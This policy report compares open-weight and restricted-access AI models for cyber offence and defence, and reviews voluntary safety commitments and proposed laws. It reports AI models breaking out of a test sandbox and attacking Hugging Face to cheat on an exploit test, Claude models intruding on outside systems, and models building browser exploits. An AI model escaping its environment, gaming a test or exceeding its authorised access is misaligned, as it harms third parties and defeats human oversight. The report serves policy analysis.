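Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a later experiment on real software, a study from October in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each. It started from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet sent to users, and it succeeded for six releases. Skilled people have long studied fixes in this way, but the model makes it cheap and requires less expertise, and having the weights lets an attacker do it with nobody watching. The fifth step of Kapoor and colleagues' method applies here too, because browser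 makers could reduce the danger by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

The marginal risk in hacking has clearly grown since 2024, when it was rated low. But it is still far from certain that open models give professional criminals much they couldn't get otherwise.

### Misuse in practice

Fake sexual images remain the clearest case of harm from open models. Kapoor and colleagues describe several incidents and see little prospect of withdrawing the image models, some of which can run on a phone. Better safeguards on future models wouldn't help, because the old ones would still be available. Kapoor and colleagues think it is more practical to act against versions tuned for this purpose and against the sites that spread the images.

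The evidence of harm from open language models is weaker. People have published "uncensored" versions of many of these models, but that doesn't prove anyone has used them to do serious damage. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported that hackers had built malware called LAMEHUG, which used an open-weight Qwen model to generate commands to run on infected computers. The malware accessed the model through Hugging Face's online service, which could have blocked it, and the commands were simple enough that the hackers could have written them in advance. The open weights therefore probably added little harm.

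Closed models have also been used in at least one serious campaign. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out much of an espionage operation against about 30 organisations. Anthropic could detect the operation because the group was using the company's servers.

If the same group had run a downloaded model on its own machines, investigators might have seen the intrusions without learning that AI was involved. A list of known incidents will therefore overstate the danger of closed models relative to open ones. Supporters of open weights can fairly reply that large harms leave traces, such as stolen data, ransom demands and malware samples, whatever tool caused them. A big wave of attacks that depended on open models would be hard to miss, but a small one could easily go unnoticed.

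The two biology studies from 2024 that found no effect have limits too. They tested the models of that time and measured access to information. Kapoor and colleagues note that information may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack, because the attacker still has to do the laboratory work. This makes the null results less reassuring, since newer models are better at helping people troubleshoot experiments. For the same reason, a high score on a written biology test doesn't prove that a novice could make a weapon.

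### What would change people's minds

The July letter's signatories want protections to respond to demonstrated harms, so a confirmed attack that depended on open weights should change their position. But they shouldn't need to wait for an attack, because tests could also provide strong evidence. In a controlled trial, novices could attempt harmless laboratory tasks with an open model, a safeguarded closed model, or only the internet. If the first group did much better than the other two, that would be strong evidence of marginal risk in biology. The equivalent evidence in hacking would be an open model that regularly completed attacks on networks with active defenders.

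If a frontier-sized model still lacked dangerous knowledge of biology after the combined attack that defeated every defence in *Deep Ignorance*, that should sway people who want to withhold the most capable weights. Dario Amodei would find the result hard to dismiss, because he has said that tests should settle whether developers can reduce the risk. It would not reduce the risk of hacking, though, so a developer might have to filter out dangerous biology and still withhold the model because it could help with hacking.

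Evidence about closed models could also change the estimate. If attackers can routinely get past the safeguards on hosted models, publishing weights adds less danger than it seems to. Supporters of open release would welcome that finding, but it would also mean the total danger was higher than people had thought.

The easiest useful experiment is probably to repeat OpenAI's worst-case test on GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. Their weights are public, so a government institute could run the test without asking the developers. The result would come too late to influence those releases, but it would give the next developer an up-to-date baseline.

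## Whether defenders do better with open weights or restricted access

A model that can break into a network can also find its weak points before an attacker does. Supporters of open weights and supporters of restricted access both want defenders to have this capability, but they disagree about how to provide it.

The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* argues that defenders need models they can inspect, adapt and run on machines they control. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, says in IT Brew's *What the latest alliance for open source AI means for cybersecurity* that open development produces "stronger defenses", because independent researchers can review each other's work and notice blind spots. Anthropic and OpenAI instead give their strongest hacking models to vetted defenders first, so those defenders can fix important software before attackers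 get comparable models.

The companies involved don't treat open weights and restricted access as mutually exclusive. IT Brew points out that Nvidia, the Linux Foundation and CrowdStrike belong to both the alliance and Anthropic's restricted programme, Project Glasswing.

### How restricted access works

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access so they could scan their own code and open-source projects. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

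The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* reported that in June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, from more than 15 countries and sectors such as energy, water and healthcare. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic to let them in.

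Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a related scheme, which the company expanded in October. Anyone can use Anthropic's ordinary models to review their own code or patch known flaws, but its filters may interrupt work such as analysing malware. Approved users get fewer interruptions and access to Mythos 5.1. The three tiers are Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. Glasswing members move into Specialized Access, for which Anthropic reviews each new applicant in depth with the US government.

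OpenAI began with its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. In April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) announced that security firms and other large companies had joined the programme to use the specialised model GPT-5.4-Cyber, and that OpenAI was providing $10 million in grants. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it said it would use its Daybreak programme to expand access and loosen the model's cyber safeguards for defenders.

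### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic publishes running figures on its results, so readers can check how often flaws found under restricted access get fixed. In a May update on Glasswing, Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with a weaker Claude model in an earlier version, though it may also have searched harder the second time.

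Repairs to open-source software have been much slower. The next table tracks the flaws that Mythos Preview and other Claude models found in open-source projects, using the 2 November counts from Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026).

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
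| Findings that those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reports that maintainers received | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers are known to have patched | 629 |

The models are good at finding flaws, since 94% of the findings that outside firms reviewed were real. But maintainers have patched only about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Even if all 629 fixes came after Glasswing's launch in April, maintainers have fixed about 90 flaws a month, and at that pace they would need about four years to clear the remaining reports.

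The situation is probably somewhat better than the dashboard shows. Many reports are recent, and Anthropic may miss fixes that maintainers make without announcing them. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside review, so some of those may be false alarms. But a patch protects only the people who install it, and the dashboard doesn't count how many people do.

The delay comes mostly from a shortage of people. Volunteers maintain many open-source projects, and some of them asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Companies that repair their own code can move faster. Anthropic says customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Security, a product that then ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a model any business could buy. That is more than the number of known repairs the open-source programme had achieved by November.

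This comparison is rough because the two sets of flaws may differ in difficulty. Still, it suggests that a defender with its own programmers gains a lot from a good model, even if it can't get the best one.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found the May figures suspicious because so few flaws had been patched and Anthropic wouldn't release the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has since published details of flaws whose disclosure period has ended. For each of the others, it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the finding, which anyone can later compare with the full report to confirm that Anthropic didn't rewrite it. Outsiders can't use the fingerprint to verify today that the flaw is real.

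### Who is left out

Anthropic considers what an organisation does, whether it can verify this, and how well the organisation protects its systems. It also considers whether a government could force the organisation to hand over its access. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

These precautions are sensible for a tool that could do serious damage if misused, but they exclude some legitimate defenders. A security company might fail the test only because its country has an intrusive government. Independent researchers can't get the two higher tiers. Approved organisations may use the model on their own systems, but they need separate permission to do security work for customers. Anthropic wasn't yet reviewing applications from companies that wanted to build the model into a security product. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw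 anyone's access.

Organizations outside a restricted-access program still benefit when a member fixes widely used software. A small clinic outside Glasswing is safer once Microsoft fixes Windows and the clinic installs the update, but it gets no such help with an appointment system that a local contractor wrote ten years ago.

Anthropic has tried to reach more of these defenders. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reported that in August the company began offering Mythos 5's security abilities through partner firms. Anthropic also created a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers.

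### What open weights give a defender

A defender who downloads a model doesn't need approval from its developer. A power company could run it inside a control network with no internet connection, where a hosted model wouldn't work. It could also fine-tune the model on its own code and past alerts, which may be too sensitive to send to a supplier.

A defender with the weights can keep the whole investigation private, while one using restricted access may have to let the developer retain data. Under its verification programme, Anthropic retains customers' data by default so that it can watch for misuse. It already exempts some customers from retention and plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

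Defenders who run an open-weight model themselves don't depend on a supplier that could refuse their requests or suspend their access. But they need suitable hardware and people who know how to run the model, which many hospitals and water utilities lack.

A downloaded model will usually be less capable too, since the best open models trail closed ones at hacking by roughly four to seven months. This may not matter for much defensive work. In OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter from August 2026, the signatories advise organisations to use cheaper models for broad coverage and save frontier models for the hardest problems. They don't mention open weights, but an open model would suit broad coverage well.

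### The attack on Hugging Face

Open-weight supporters most often cite the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when, DW reports, two of them escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face over the internet. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later conclusion that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test. The agent had apparently inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions.

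The attack began with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of Hugging Face's machines. Over a weekend, the attacker stole credentials and spread to several internal groups of computers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the attacker accessed a limited set of internal datasets, but the company found no sign that the attacker had altered any public models or datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI confirmed its role the following week.

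To find out what had happened, Hugging Face's staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions. They first tried hosted models, which DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The models' filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM 5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on their own hardware. It helped them reconstruct the timeline, work out which credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

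So an open model did help the response. The time saved is Hugging Face's own estimate, and the company has an interest in open models because it hosts them. But its account is fairly restrained, and the company says the experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Nvidia made a stronger claim about the episode when it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance. According to Help Net Security's *Tech giants form alliance to put open AI in cyber defenders’ hands* (2026), Nvidia said Hugging Face had used GLM 5.2 to "contain the intrusion". Hugging Face credits the model only with the analysis. Its staff closed the original flaw, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They may well have used the analysis to identify which credentials to replace, but that is much less than containing the attack. Fortune (2026) also overstated the Chinese model's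 role by crediting it with detecting the attack. An AI-assisted monitoring system detected it, and Hugging Face doesn't say which model that system used.

The lessons were more awkward for the closed developers, since an OpenAI model had carried out the attack. DW reports that Anthropic checked its own tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems.

The blocked requests matter more to the dispute about access than the attack itself does. Restricted access might have prevented the blocks, because Anthropic already had a verification programme meant to lift them for security professionals. Hugging Face didn't say whether it had applied. Applying during the attack would probably have been too late, since a decision can now take seven business days. Approval also wouldn't have solved the problem of sending stolen credentials to an outside company.

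Hugging Face advises having a capable model vetted and ready to run in-house before an incident. It doesn't have to be the most capable model, since GLM 5.2 was good enough despite being some months behind the frontier.

The case also doesn't show whether open weights or restricted access is better for finding and repairing flaws, because Hugging Face used the model to investigate an attack. A fairer test would give an open model and Mythos the same software, time and budget, then count the confirmed flaws each found and the working patches each wrote.

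### Joint warnings from the industry

The August letter shows how much the two camps can agree on when they don't address whether to release weights. Satter of Reuters reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and more than 100 others issued it on 27 August to warn of a coming wave of AI-driven attacks. Hugging Face also signed, according to TechInformed. The signatories urged governments to expand trusted access programmes faster, and asked AI companies to provide money, training and practical help for defenders with few resources.

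Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle signed a second, narrower joint statement on 2 December. Two US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), urged organisations to adopt post-quantum encryption, which should withstand attacks by quantum computers. In the statement, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic, Apple Join Call For Encryption Overhaul On AI Threat* (2026), the companies "strongly support" the guidance and ask organisations to move as soon as possible.

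They issued the statement in their own names rather than through an industry body, although five of the eight belong to the Frontier Model Forum. The statement does not mention open weights.

The agencies acted after AI companies told them about discoveries that affect some encryption now in use. Anthropic had disclosed that unreleased Claude models found flaws in some methods, including a theoretical way to solve some of the mathematical problems behind two of the post-quantum standards. It isn't clear whether the agencies issued the joint statement in response to this work. CISA said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", while Cloudflare's chief executive called the matter urgent and said he couldn't yet give all the details.

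The episode shows the appeal of keeping the strongest models closed for a while, since a few companies could warn the government before attackers had the same tools. The drawback is that everyone else has to act on a warning they can't check. Speed matters even more here than with ordinary flaws, because new encryption won't protect anything adversaries have already copied. Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026) reported the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later.

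### Whether the repairs come in time

Restricted access helps only if defenders use the head start to fix flaws. If open models reach today's closed ones in about half a year, the programme has to get most of the important fixes made and installed within that time. Mozilla's results suggest that a well-staffed company can do this. Most of the open-source projects can't at their present pace. Three security organisations concluded in a report cited by CyberScoop that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

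Publishing the strongest weights immediately would not obviously help those projects, which already receive more reports than they can handle. It would also let attackers search the same code while most known flaws were still unpatched. Open models would help more if they could also test reports and write reliable fixes, and if someone paid the maintainers to review the results. Anthropic has said it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting patches installed.

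For the most capable models, a period of restricted access looks better than immediate open release, provided it leads to repairs. Older open models are still useful for private investigations and routine scanning. The case for restriction would weaken if the backlog of repairs stayed large until attackers caught up, because defenders outside the programme would have gone without the model for little benefit.

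Who gets access matters almost as much as speed. A head start for 200 large organisations does little for a regional hospital unless it also covers the firms that write and maintain the hospital's software. Developers decide whom to admit, with some help from the US government, and the developers may have commercial reasons to favour a customer over a competitor. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also publish the admission rules and hear appeals from defenders who were turned away.

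## Voluntary commitments and how they treat open models

Developers write the rules of their access programmes and many of their safety promises, and can change them when they like, though a government backs a few of the promises. Three sets of promises matter most for frontier models: the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024; the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025; and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from 29 September 2026.

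| | Seoul commitments | EU code, safety chapter | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies, later 20 | Most large Western developers, but not Meta | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI |
| Main promise | Publish a safety framework and keep to it | Assess and reduce severe risks, and report to a regulator | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee |
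| Direct enforcement | None | The European Commission, through the AI Act | None |
| Open weights | No exemption, but the security promises cover only unreleased weights | No exemption for models with systemic risk | No separate provision in the four promises |

### The Seoul commitments

Ten of the first 16 signatories were North American: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceXAI). The others were Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax joined later.

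Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how it planned to stay below them and what it would do if a model crossed one. The strictest promise was not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company couldn't bring the risk back below its threshold.

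That promise has no exception for open weights, and publishing a model is surely a way of deploying it. Read strictly, the promise is harder to keep for an open release than for a hosted one, because the developer can't count filters or account bans among its safeguards. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its own safeguards are adequate, so a developer that wants to publish can usually interpret the promise in a way that allows it.

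The signatories also promised to protect their weights from theft, but only "unreleased" weights. This limit is sensible because anyone can already download released weights. However, a company can end its duty by publishing the weights, and the commitments don't require it to justify that decision separately.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on anyone who offers a general-purpose model in Europe. Companies that sign the code agree to meet those duties in the way it sets out. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all such developers, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to those whose models have "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and the Commission can designate other models too.

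A signatory to the safety chapter must first write a framework, much as under the Seoul commitments. For each model, it then has to consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and large-scale manipulation of people. It tests the model, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. It also has to report serious incidents.

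The AI Act exempts developers of qualifying open-source models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the models. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

To qualify as open source, a model must have public weights and a licence that lets people use, change and share it. The Commission's guidelines rule out licences that forbid commercial use or restrict companies with more than a certain number of users. This excludes Cohere's Command A and probably Meta's Llama models, so Europe in effect has a third definition of open source, alongside those of the Open Source Initiative and the AI Alliance.

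Models with systemic risk don't get the exemption, no matter how permissive their licence is. Publishing a model gives outsiders much of the information that the paperwork would have contained, so a regulator can waive the paperwork, but publication doesn't reduce what the model can do. The Act also notes that a developer may find it harder to comply after an open release, which makes advance notice of such models especially valuable.

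The safety chapter requires developers to consider their release plans when choosing safeguards, and to make those safeguards robust enough against attacks such as hostile fine-tuning. It suggests withholding the weights at first as one safeguard. This is close to the conditional position in the companies' own frameworks, except that a regulator sees the developer's reasoning.

The chapter also exempts a developer from its protections against theft if the developer's model is less capable than one that people can already download. This makes sense for a single model, because a thief would gain little. But every strong open release, such as Kimi K3, then lowers the security that European rules require of weaker closed models. The Frontier Model Forum's worry about moving baselines applies here, though only to protections against theft.

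The rules are weakest for people who modify a downloaded model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Someone who does this and posts the result online would therefore fall outside these duties, though other laws might still apply.

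### Who signed the European code

The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed despite fearing that the code and the Act would slow AI development in Europe, and that parts of them might force it to reveal trade secrets.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that it created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond what the AI Act required. xAI signed only the safety chapter, complaining that the copyright chapter went too far and that other parts would be very bad for innovation. The large Chinese developers were not among the signatories.

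Meta was still the best-known publisher of open weights when it refused to sign, but it didn't give defending them as its reason. The other companies' choices also suggest that support for open weights didn't determine who signed. Mistral, which depends on them much more heavily than Meta, signed the whole code, while xAI accepted the chapter that is hardest on powerful open models and rejected the two that are easiest on them.

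A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must still comply with the AI Act. It has to show its compliance in some other way and can expect more questions from the AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw or recall a model, though this would have little effect on copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

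### The White House accord

The accord is a single page. The Western Journal quoted its wording at length in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), and each company agreed to four things:

- run internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking into other systems;
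- give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and to see that problems get fixed;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
- put an independent committee of the board in charge of overseeing all this.

President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", as Kumari reports in *US AI accord*, but it creates no new legal duty. It also names no common auditor or test method, so two companies could hire auditors who check different things and both meet their commitments. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which might reduce these differences, and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI has the same aim.

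On 3 December the companies and the White House set dates for some of the promises. According to CNA, by 31 December 2026 each company will have an internal team and an external auditor in place, and will have announced a process for controls that keep models from accessing technical systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 each company will have minimum internal standards for its controls. The companies also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that date to review compliance, which is softer wording than for the other deadlines.

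Three of the six signatories have a direct interest in how the commitments treat open weights. Nvidia publishes its best models, Meta has promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and SpaceXAI has promised to publish those of the Grok models. If Meta publishes Muse Spark 1.2 in February, the release will come after all these deadlines have passed.

The controls on training would apply in full, because Meta can monitor what the model learns and how it behaves before release. After release, Meta can honour the first promise only for the copies it runs itself.

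Meta's internal team could still fix flaws in later versions. The auditor and the board committee would be more useful if Meta involved them before publication. The auditor could check whether Meta had tested a version of the model with its refusals removed, and the committee could block publication until it had seen the result. Both steps fit the accord's wording, but neither is compulsory because the four promises make no special provision for open release.

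Most of the remaining responsibility would pass to whoever runs the model. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that the signatories claim to speak for companies "deploying" frontier models as well as those training them. Many more companies deploy these models than train them, and it is unclear whether the deployers will adopt the accord. Microsoft and Amazon, which host other developers' open models on their clouds, did not sign. If they applied the accord's controls to those models, the controls would cover many ordinary users of open models, but not people running private copies.

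A later set of promises, the Dumfries House Principles on AI, is even looser. King Charles launched the principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, with executives from several frontier developers present. One principle, quoted in The National, is that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". That would be a sensible starting point for open-weight models, whose developers and deployers often don't know each other. But the principles are not binding, and their aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system", according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026).

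### Whether companies keep their promises

The Seoul commitments are the easiest to check because anyone can see whether a company has published its framework. METR's December 2025 list has twelve companies with published policies, all of them Seoul signatories. Ten months after the deadline, the other eight of the 20 signatories were not on the list: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax.

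Six of those eight publish the weights of major models; Inflection and Samsung are the exceptions. So the Seoul commitments have worked least well on the developers whose mistakes are hardest to undo. Some of the gaps may have innocent explanations. Several of these companies may think their models are too weak to count as frontier models, and Mistral or IBM could have given a framework to the AI Office without publishing it. Zhipu has less of an excuse, since its GLM models are among the most capable available to download in 2026.

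Some companies on the list met the deadline only technically. xAI published a draft in February 2025 that applied to future models, and released the finished policy in August, three months after its own deadline. Google published a framework on time, but in March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the model's safety report. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about testing. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The promise is vague enough about timing that both claims are defensible.

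SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the twelve published frameworks in 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, and gave them scores from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practices from all twelve would have scored 52%, so companies could have avoided much of the shortfall without new research.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, grades companies on what they do as well as what they publish. No company scored above a C+ in its December 2025 index. Evidence from 2026 is less comprehensive but also suggests shortcomings. The outside review of Google DeepMind's latest framework found that it had improved but still relied too much on the company's own judgment.

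These grades mostly measure how far companies are from what the graders consider good practice. They don't measure whether a company broke its promises, because the Seoul commitments are loose enough that a company could score 8% and still claim to have kept them.

Jennifer Wang and colleagues came closer to testing compliance in 2025, when they checked whether 16 companies had publicly shown that they were keeping the voluntary commitments they made to the White House under President Biden. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting unreleased weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Companies have good reason not to publish details of their security, so some of those zeros may reflect secrecy more than neglect. Outsiders can't tell which, and this is a problem because only the public is supposed to hold companies to the commitment.

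Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, made a stricter promise to pause training if the company's safeguards did not keep up with its models' abilities. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A reasonable argument for the change is that if the most careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. But every developer except the leader can use this argument, and even the leader can use it when its lead is small. The new policy is also in tension with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks the company can't control, which had no exception for competition, and nobody is responsible for deciding whether the two are compatible.

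### From promise to legal duty

A voluntary promise can gain legal force in two main ways. The first is through laws against deception. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads customers about something that affects their choices, even if the company made the claim voluntarily.

If one of the accord's signatories told business customers in January that an independent auditor monitors its models, when it hadn't hired one, the statement would be false and the FTC would have a fairly easy case. Lawyers choose words like "aim" to limit this kind of liability. The FTC would have a much harder case against a company whose board committee hadn't met, because the company said only that it would aim to hold the meeting.

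Deception cases also tend to be slow. The FTC accused Facebook in 2011 of breaking its privacy promises, and the company settled by accepting an order to stop. Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty only in 2019, after the FTC accused it of violating that order. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind.

Politics may also complicate enforcement. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of four officials leading the White House's Super Intelligence Force, according to Crowell & Moring. Members of the force met the companies in December to set the accord's deadlines, so he is well placed to notice if a company misses one. But he would also have to decide whether to act on it, which could reflect badly on a programme the president launched.

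The larger weakness is that deception law enforces only a promise's current wording. A company doesn't deceive anyone if it openly rewrites its promise, as Anthropic did in February, before breaking it. It could release a model's weights the day after publishing a new policy that allows it.

California has partly written voluntary safety commitments into law. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law treats making a model available for others to modify or copy as deployment, so it covers open releases. A developer can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

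California's legislators also addressed one of the gaps in the White House accord. Crowell & Moring notes that the state adopted a process for validating AI auditors in October, so an "independent" auditor there may eventually have to meet a standard the companies didn't choose.

### The FRONTIER Act

The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would go further than California's law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a longer June draft that would have had outside auditors judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, not only whether the company followed them. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called those audits the draft's best section.

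According to the commentator amuse, in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the bill would require large developers to publish a framework covering dangerous thresholds, the security of their weights and decisions about deployment, and to pass a yearly audit. Developers that have more than $5 billion in revenue and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation".

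The verifier would have access to the company's unredacted records and assessments at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, according to a summary from Lori Trahan's office (2026). The Secretary could then issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the model's development or deployment, according to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation.

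This procedure would work well for an open-weight model before publication but badly afterwards. A verifier that saw alarming results while the company still held the weights privately could trigger an order to stop the release. If the results came a day after publication, thousands of people could download the model before the 72 hours were up, and an order would come too late to stop them.

The dispute over the bill is about both its contents and how it might later change. Mowshowitz describes the first analysis he saw, whose author accepted that the bill doesn't kill open-source AI but objected that a regulator could later move the thresholds. He replies that no law can both deal with catastrophic risks and guarantee that anyone may publish any open model, whatever happens. He finds it strange that people see the bill as an attack on open source when, according to a reply he cites, it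 barely restricts open models while imposing costs on closed laboratories. He also admitted that he hadn't yet studied the bill in detail.

He is right that the absolute guarantee is impossible. But the critics have a more modest worry, that officials could quietly lower a threshold until it covered university projects and start-ups. Congress could address that by fixing the thresholds in the statute, or by requiring evidence of marginal risk before anyone lowered them. Neither change would exempt a dangerous model just because it was open.

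The bill would affect some open models, because its tiers depend on a developer's size, not on how it releases its models. Meta and Google are almost certainly large enough to need a verifier. The bill would place much lighter requirements on a small company that released an equally dangerous model, a weakness it shares with Anthropic's June proposal.

Amuse's main objection is that verifiers could become a different kind of gatekeeper. If only a handful of organisations qualify, developers could wait months for an assessment, and the shortage could hold back new competitors as effectively as a ban. The bill's sponsors seem to have anticipated this, since the bill would require government auditors to examine the market for verifiers every year. Representative Josh Gottheimer, another Democrat, thinks private verifiers aren't enough and wants the government to review the most advanced models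 itself.

The dispute over state law may affect the bill's chances more than the dispute over open models. The sponsors want one national standard, and Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that their bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Mowshowitz worries that the official in charge might have no interest in enforcing the new rules, and by then the states could have lost the power to step in. If that happened, a developer's published framework, which is already enforceable in California, would have less force than it does now.

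In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, but no vote appears to have taken place as of early December. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of that Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and several incoming committee leaders are already competing over who gets to handle AI.
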